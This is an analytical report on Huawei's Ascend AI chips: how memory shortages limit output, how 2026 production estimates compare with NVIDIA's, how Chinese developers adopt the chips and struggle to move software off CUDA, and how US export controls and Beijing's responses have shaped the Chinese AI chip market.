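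Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. The 13 million stacks hold 208 million GB, and Epoch assumes that 80 percent, or 166 million GB, went to Huawei. By its estimate, Huawei had used about 122 million GB by the end of 2025 to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including the fifth lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would supply 280,000 more 910Cs at the same loss rate. Epoch adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory met part of the demand in 2025, which left more of the stockpile unused.

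The replacement has to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which makes ordinary memory in large quantities but started late on HBM. At the end of 2025, CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes about five months, so much of the growth in 2026 will not reach customers until 2027.

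Huawei gets around the shortage with the 950PR. It says only that it designed the chip's memory itself, but Epoch AI believes the memory is close to LPDDR, the type used in phones and laptops, which CXMT can already make in volume. Epoch AI bases this partly on a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it mainly for prefill.

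Dividing the work between two chips lets Huawei use slower memory in one and save its HBM for the other, the 950DT. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, which is correct for a chip that has to do everything. Epoch expects even the 950DT to have 96 GB in 2026 instead of the full 144 GB, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

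### How many chips in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, partly because they count different things.

| Source | 2025 estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | AI chips made by China, as forecast in June 2025 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 400,000 | 910Cs, taken from the high end of reported plans |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 910Cs, a deliberately generous assumption |
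| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs, including those with TSMC dies and foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | all Ascend chips, including those with foreign parts |

SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 is 805,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations also cites SemiAnalysis, but mistakenly gives 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for that year, which it attributes to the memory shortage. The range in the SemiAnalysis text is 250,000 to 300,000, and it is a forecast for 2026 that covers only the 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support.

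Because of this mistake, the Council presents 800,000 chips as twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier. SemiAnalysis's count includes some weaker 910Bs, so its total has the computing power of about 730,000 910Cs. The Council's "aggressive" case for 2025 is therefore close to the best estimate available, and its middle case is probably much too low.

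The Commerce Department's figure is harder to explain. It may leave out chips with dies from TSMC, but Patel and colleagues consider it wrong. Huawei could settle the matter but has not, and when it announced a supernode total covering more than 370 customers in September 2026, it did not break down shipments, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

### Adding up 2026

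Epoch AI calculates how many chips each source of memory can support in 2026. The last column gives these numbers in H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and each 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
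| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the small difference comes from rounding and from the speed assumed for the 910C. NVIDIA's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's chips provide 3.8 percent as much computing power. NVIDIA makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is more than six times as fast, which gives it about 26 times Huawei's total. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range puts Huawei at 6 percent of NVIDIA's total.

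The number of chips is fairly credible. It matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, although the 750,000 950PRs come from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than a calculation of memory supply. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are also close to what SemiAnalysis forecast a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

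SMIC's factories may also limit how many chips Huawei can make. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing NVIDIA than China's ability to design chips. With the illustrative yields above, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would take about 9,000 wafers a month, or 15 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis attributes to SMIC. If the true yields were a third as high, they would take 26,000 a month, which would be hard to find because phone processors and 14 other chip designers also need that capacity. Huawei is also building its own factories, though how much they produce is unclear. Memory is probably the tighter limit on the 950DT, but nobody outside the two companies knows SMIC's yields well enough to rule out a shortage of dies for the 950PR. Epoch accepts that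 such a shortage would make its forecasts upper bounds.

The Council on Foreign Relations reaches almost the same percentage as Epoch because the differences between their assumptions largely cancel out. The Council's high case for 2026 assumes 2 million Ascends, half of them 910Cs, and 6.75 million NVIDIA chips, which puts Huawei at about 4 percent. It assumes a third more Huawei chips than Epoch does, and a stronger mix of them. But it also assumes more NVIDIA chips, and its 4 percent implies that the average NVIDIA chip is a little over seven times as fast as the average Ascend, a slightly larger gap than in Epoch's model. (The Council measures speed by total processing performance, Epoch by FP8 arithmetic.)

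Both models use the manufacturers' figures for chip speed, so they are not independent checks on how the chips perform in use. Their agreement mainly shows that the gap would remain wide at any plausible level of production. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as Epoch expects, its output would be less than 8 percent of NVIDIA's.

### Can volume make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's strategy depends on having many chips where NVIDIA has few. Epoch and the Council both argue that this cannot work in the next few years. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

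1. The computing power a company produces is the number of its chips multiplied by their speed.
2. NVIDIA's average chip in 2026 is more than six times as fast, so Huawei would need to make more than six times as many chips to draw level.
3. Huawei makes a quarter as many, and a shortage of HBM will hold it back until about 2028.
4. By the time memory is easier to get, NVIDIA's chips will be further ahead.

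Epoch AI supports the last step by looking only at Ascends with Chinese HBM. In 2026 NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 it has only 11 times as much HBM but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Even if China's memory industry did very well, Huawei's output would still be about 1 percent of NVIDIA's.

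That 1 percent understates what Huawei can do without foreign memory, because it leaves out the 950PR. If CXMT supplies the 950PR as well, Chinese memory is enough for 990,000 chips in 2026, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 2 percent of NVIDIA's output. Epoch saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of later chips with slower memory. In September 2026, however, Huawei split the 960 into two versions as well (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and the 960PR could also use slower memory.

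The strategy still falls short under more generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, Epoch estimates that it would reach 11 percent of NVIDIA's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as much Chinese wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects NVIDIA to produce in 2028, and the 2030 estimate relies on guessed specifications for a chip Huawei has not described.

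The first step counts arithmetic speed, which is the wrong measure for much of inference because decode depends on memory bandwidth. Huawei does better on bandwidth. With Chinese HBM alone, it would have 1.4 percent of NVIDIA's total in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, about three times its share of computing power in each year. Counting every source of memory in the table above raises the 2026 figure to between 5 and 6 percent. Bandwidth is the fairer measure for a country that mainly wants to run models, but even at the higher figure NVIDIA would have almost 20 times as much.

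The smuggling estimates are much weaker than the rest of the model. Epoch AI takes two distributors suspected of sending Samsung memory to China, treats any unusual rise in their revenue as smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80 percent of it to Huawei. It calls the result "highly speculative". Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed in 2025, when the distributors' revenue returned to normal. The smuggled memory has little effect on Huawei's estimated share in 2026, which would fall from 3.8 to about 3.2 percent without any in either year and rise to about 4.5 percent with twice as much.

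A more serious objection is that neither company's output measures its country's computing power. NVIDIA sells its chips all over the world, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance rent some of them in foreign data centres. Both countries also have other chip designers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival, would add 12 percent to its high estimate of Huawei's computing power for 2025, while Google's chips would add 34 percent to NVIDIA's. Including both would lower the Chinese share from about 5 percent to about 4. Counting chips by where they are used, or by who rents them, would raise it. The 26-to-one ratio therefore compares only two manufacturers, and the difference between what American and Chinese laboratories can use is probably smaller.

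### What Huawei says about supply

Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Huawei's future chip sales would depend on how much it could supply, not on how hard it pushed its products. *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线* (梁, 2026) reports that Huawei was selling everything it made and that Xu expected the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, perhaps later in China. He also said that the quantity of 950PRs on the market was "not very large", according to the transcript in *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (芯智讯, 2026). The older 910C had sold out in China by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

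The demand Huawei describes would exhaust its output on any of the recent estimates, though a company has some interest in telling customers that its products are scarce. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, on clusters of roughly 200,000 chips. Huawei was already installing and testing one cluster of 256,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), which reproduces the company's summary of the session. Six or seven clusters of 200,000 would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, nearly everything Huawei makes in 2026. Training also calls for the 950DT, and Epoch's estimate of 320,000 for the year would fill only about 1.6 such clusters.

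## Who in China uses Ascend chips, and for what

Chinese companies use Ascend chips mainly to run models that have already been trained. They still prefer NVIDIA's chips for training their largest models when they can get them. The known exceptions are Huawei's own models and some smaller ones. Even so, Huawei now appears to sell more AI chips in China than NVIDIA. The US government restricted NVIDIA's sales, and the Chinese government then kept out most of the chips that NVIDIA was still allowed to sell.

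### Four things "runs on Ascend" can mean

A headline that links a model to Ascend may mean only that someone got the model to run on the chip. It may also mean that a company uses Ascend machines to serve the model to customers, or that developers used them to fine-tune it, which means giving a finished model some further training. The strongest meaning is that developers pre-trained the model on Ascend. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words, demands by far the most from chips and software.

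Many models can run on Ascend. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, adapted its GLM-5 model to Ascend and six other families of Chinese chips when it released the model in February 2026. This doesn't show which chips Zhipu used to train it. MiniMax's claim about the speed of its M4 model on the 950DT is also about running the model, not training it.

Serving customers is more demanding, because the system has to be fast and reliable all day. Huawei's cloud business serves its customers on CloudMatrix 384. Others are still experimenting. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the telecom operator China Mobile Hubei and Huawei tested an Ascend system for long conversations and code generation on a live network in June 2026.

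*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes the most ambitious known case of fine-tuning, the "full-parameter post-training" of DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend supernode. This adjusts every number in the model instead of training a small add-on, so the chips must store and exchange corrections for the whole model, as in pre-training, though for a much shorter time. The paper is good evidence that Ascend can handle this kind of work, but it does not show where DeepSeek pre-trained V4.

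DeepSeek's best-known attempt at pre-training on Ascend failed. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA.

Huawei has done better with its own models. Its paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes pre-training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips running at 30 percent of their rated speed. This shows that Ascend can pre-train a large model, but Huawei's engineers know the chips and can change the software themselves, while an outside laboratory has to report a fault and wait for a fix. The run also used far fewer chips than the 200,000-chip clusters that Huawei expects Chinese laboratories to want.

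Utilisation usually falls as clusters grow. 李 reports Huawei's claim that its network raises utilisation on 100,000 chips from 20 to 35 percent. That 1.75-fold increase is much smaller than the 2.75-fold increase in 杨's account of the same conference, and it is easier to reconcile with Huawei's own figure that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time.

The clearest case of training on Ascend chips outside Huawei is GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026 that Zhipu says it trained on Ascend servers from start to finish. It is far smaller than the leading language models. Huawei describes the 30-billion-parameter Pangu model in one of its new phones as entirely Chinese. It is unclear whether that description includes the chips used to train the model.

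In an interview that 董 reports, Huawei's Xu said that large numbers of models would be trained on supernodes with the 950DT from 2027. He said the supernodes were still in testing but had done very well at training so far. Xu has an obvious interest in saying so, but his prediction is specific enough to check.

### Why it is hard to leave CUDA

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming library. PyTorch runs each operation with a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. Kernels for NVIDIA's chips use CUDA, which dates from 2007, while those for Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN, released in 2018.

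*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, describes the software that has to replace CUDA. An adapter matches PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels, and CANN supplies its own compiler and its own library for communication between chips. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, needs a separate Ascend plugin that rewrites or overrides large parts of the original. Developers have to update each of these layers whenever the NVIDIA version changes. According to the study, the plugin's match with the CUDA version is "partial and version-dependent", so a feature may be missing or work only in certain releases.

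Custom kernels, which leading laboratories write to get more speed out of their chips, are the hardest part to move to Ascend. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices, another for simpler operations on rows of numbers, and a third for moving data. A fast kernel has to keep all three busy, so the programmer has to plan the calculation again, which takes much longer than translating it line by line.

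Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary, told reporters that Ascend's first obstacle had been software rather than hardware, and that the barrier had still been enormous two years earlier. He said academic researchers had grown up with CUDA and were used to its convenience. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. They expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they had no choice.

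Bugs do more damage in training than in inference. If a server fails while answering questions, another can take over. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all and force the developer to restart from the last saved copy. For illustration, if each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 6,000 chips would have a failure about every seven hours, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. Software that copes well with a small test can therefore fail in a long run.

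### Will use improve the software?

The Ascend 950 should be easier to program. In his September 2025 speech, Xu said it lets programmers write instructions for a single thread, as in CUDA, while still supporting the style of earlier Ascends. It can also fetch data from memory in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when a program needs small, scattered pieces. CUDA programs still won't run on it unchanged, but programmers can keep more of the original design when adapting them.

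Huawei has also made CANN open source, and in September 2026 it said that an outside community now drives the development. By Huawei's count, as 李 reports, more than 5,000 developers are active each month, and 61 percent of them work outside the company. NVIDIA claims millions of CUDA developers. That figure is not limited to people active in one open-source project each month, so the two counts are not comparable, but CUDA still has far more developers.

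Epoch AI argues that Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power could speed up improvements to Ascend's software. NVIDIA's software became good partly because leading laboratories pushed its chips to their limits and exposed bottlenecks, which NVIDIA then removed. The shortage gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to do the same for Ascend. Because they tend to publish their models, they may also be more willing than American companies to show a supplier how their models work.

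Some evidence suggests this is happening. The new communication library that Hu and colleagues built with Huawei's engineers nearly doubled throughput on one production workload. AMD's hundredfold gain within 26 days shows how fast a chip's performance can improve once skilled people work on one model. But both gains were in inference, and Huawei's worst problems have been in training. Outsiders will find the faults in long training runs only by attempting them, and Epoch notes that Chinese laboratories still choose NVIDIA hardware when they can get it.

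The argument is also weaker because Huawei cannot make enough chips, so many developers who might find and fix CANN's faults have no Ascends to work on. Epoch itself calls the process "nascent" and puts CANN years behind CUDA. If an outside laboratory pre-trained a leading language model on Ascend, that would be much better evidence of progress than the number of developers.

### Who sells the most AI chips in China

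Market share can mean a share of the chips sold, of the money paid for them, or of their combined computing power. These shares differ a lot when one company's chips are faster and more expensive. A share of one year's sales also differs from a share of the chips in use, which include NVIDIA chips bought in earlier years.

Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes him but does not give his definition of the market. It also includes estimates from Bernstein, a brokerage. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) includes estimates from TrendForce.

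| Estimate | Supplier | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, AI chips | NVIDIA | about 40% | about 8% |
| Bernstein, AI chips | Huawei | about 40% | about 50% |
| TrendForce, AI servers | all foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce, AI servers | Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| TrendForce, AI servers | Chinese internet companies' own chips | 20% | 23% |

Bernstein and TrendForce must be measuring different things, because Bernstein gives NVIDIA alone a larger share for 2025 than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers together. They agree on the direction of change, though. In July 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also put Chinese chips above half of the market. Its title indicates that NVIDIA still led in training the most advanced models.

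In the autumn Xu went further and said that Ascend "should" already have overtaken NVIDIA in China. He cautioned that NVIDIA's share is hard to measure and that he was relying on the data Huawei could collect, but headlines left this out.

NVIDIA's own accounts support him on official sales. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at an average of about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, nearly all of it for China. This comparison leaves out NVIDIA chips that are smuggled into China or that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it does not show that Chinese laboratories get most of their computing power from Huawei.

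Huawei also has Chinese rivals. Cambricon, which TrendForce names with Huawei as a leader among domestic suppliers, sells accelerators to other companies. Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin began by supplying their parent companies, so TrendForce probably counts much of their output as internet companies' own chips. Hygon makes server CPUs as well as accelerators. These companies reduce China's dependence on NVIDIA, but they compete with Huawei for scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as the others expand.

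### How NVIDIA lost its Chinese sales

In April 2025, Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, a weakened chip NVIDIA had designed for China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) says the requirement took NVIDIA's chips off the Chinese market for a time. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, Washington later let H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Beijing then refused to let the chips in, which the Council on Foreign Relations thought was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better.

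On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve exports of the more capable H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The United States also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country on their way to China.

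Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large imports. By November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. Together, the waiting chips have about 70 percent of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing gave up that computing power to protect domestic suppliers, which counts against the Council's view that it refused the H20 only to bargain for a stronger chip, unless it was holding out for one stronger than the H200.

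On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Huang had resigned the week before. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The new chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to an explanation when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). NVIDIA also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Beijing's restrictions may have been reason enough, since more chips would only have gone to a warehouse. The decision cost NVIDIA little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter and its earlier forecast had assumed no such sales.

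The day before the announcement, the US Commerce Department filed a new rule that took effect on 19 November. It targets Chinese companies that rent NVIDIA chips abroad, so it does not by itself explain the halt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, the export-control measure of computing power. About 760 H100s would reach that limit, as would about 220 B300s, or roughly three of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

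China's commerce ministry objected strongly to the rule. Chinese companies that can no longer rent NVIDIA chips abroad will probably want more Ascends. But Huawei already sells every Ascend it makes, so the rule will do little for its sales until it can produce more.

### Did the controls help Huawei?

Huang argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He accepted that national security came first, but thought the United States could protect itself and still compete for Chinese customers.

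Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a Chinese company has little reason to struggle with CANN while it can buy NVIDIA chips, but that once it cannot rely on them, it has to invest in Chinese hardware, and its spending and its engineers' work improve that hardware. Tech Policy Press says that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for domestic ones.

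The Council on Foreign Relations replies that Huawei's shortage of chips shows the controls are working. In its view, computing power is the only important part of AI in which the United States is clearly ahead, and it would be foolish to give up that lead by selling chips to China. It estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029.

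The calculation holds up. In the Council's high estimate, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, equivalent to about 1.3 million and 2 million H100s. Three million H200s are equivalent to about three million H100s. To match them in a year, Huawei would have to make almost six million 950s, or about three million of the faster 960s. On Epoch's lower estimate of Huawei's output, the H200s would equal more than three years of production at the 2026 rate.

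The Council's figure of three million is the weak point in its argument, because the Council assumed that Chinese companies would get as many H200s as NVIDIA was willing to export, and Beijing did not let them. The argument also depends on Chinese laboratories using the extra computing power to build better models, which seems likely because DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

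Huang's side assumes that Chinese customers would have stayed with NVIDIA without US export controls. NVIDIA's 95 percent share suggests that they wanted to. But Huawei launched its first Ascend in 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago. On this view, Beijing would keep developing its own chips even if it could buy more American ones.

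The export controls probably sped up Huawei's rise by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from NVIDIA. The events of 2026 suggest that lifting the controls does not reverse this effect, because Beijing kept out most H200s even though Washington allowed their sale. This counts against Huang's remedy, though he could fairly answer that the permission came too late.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are less contested. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy institute, thinks the chip controls speed up China's progress but wants to keep the equipment controls, which it calls a significant near-term chokepoint. Huang's complaint does not apply to the equipment controls, because they limit what Huawei can make without taking away any of NVIDIA's customers.
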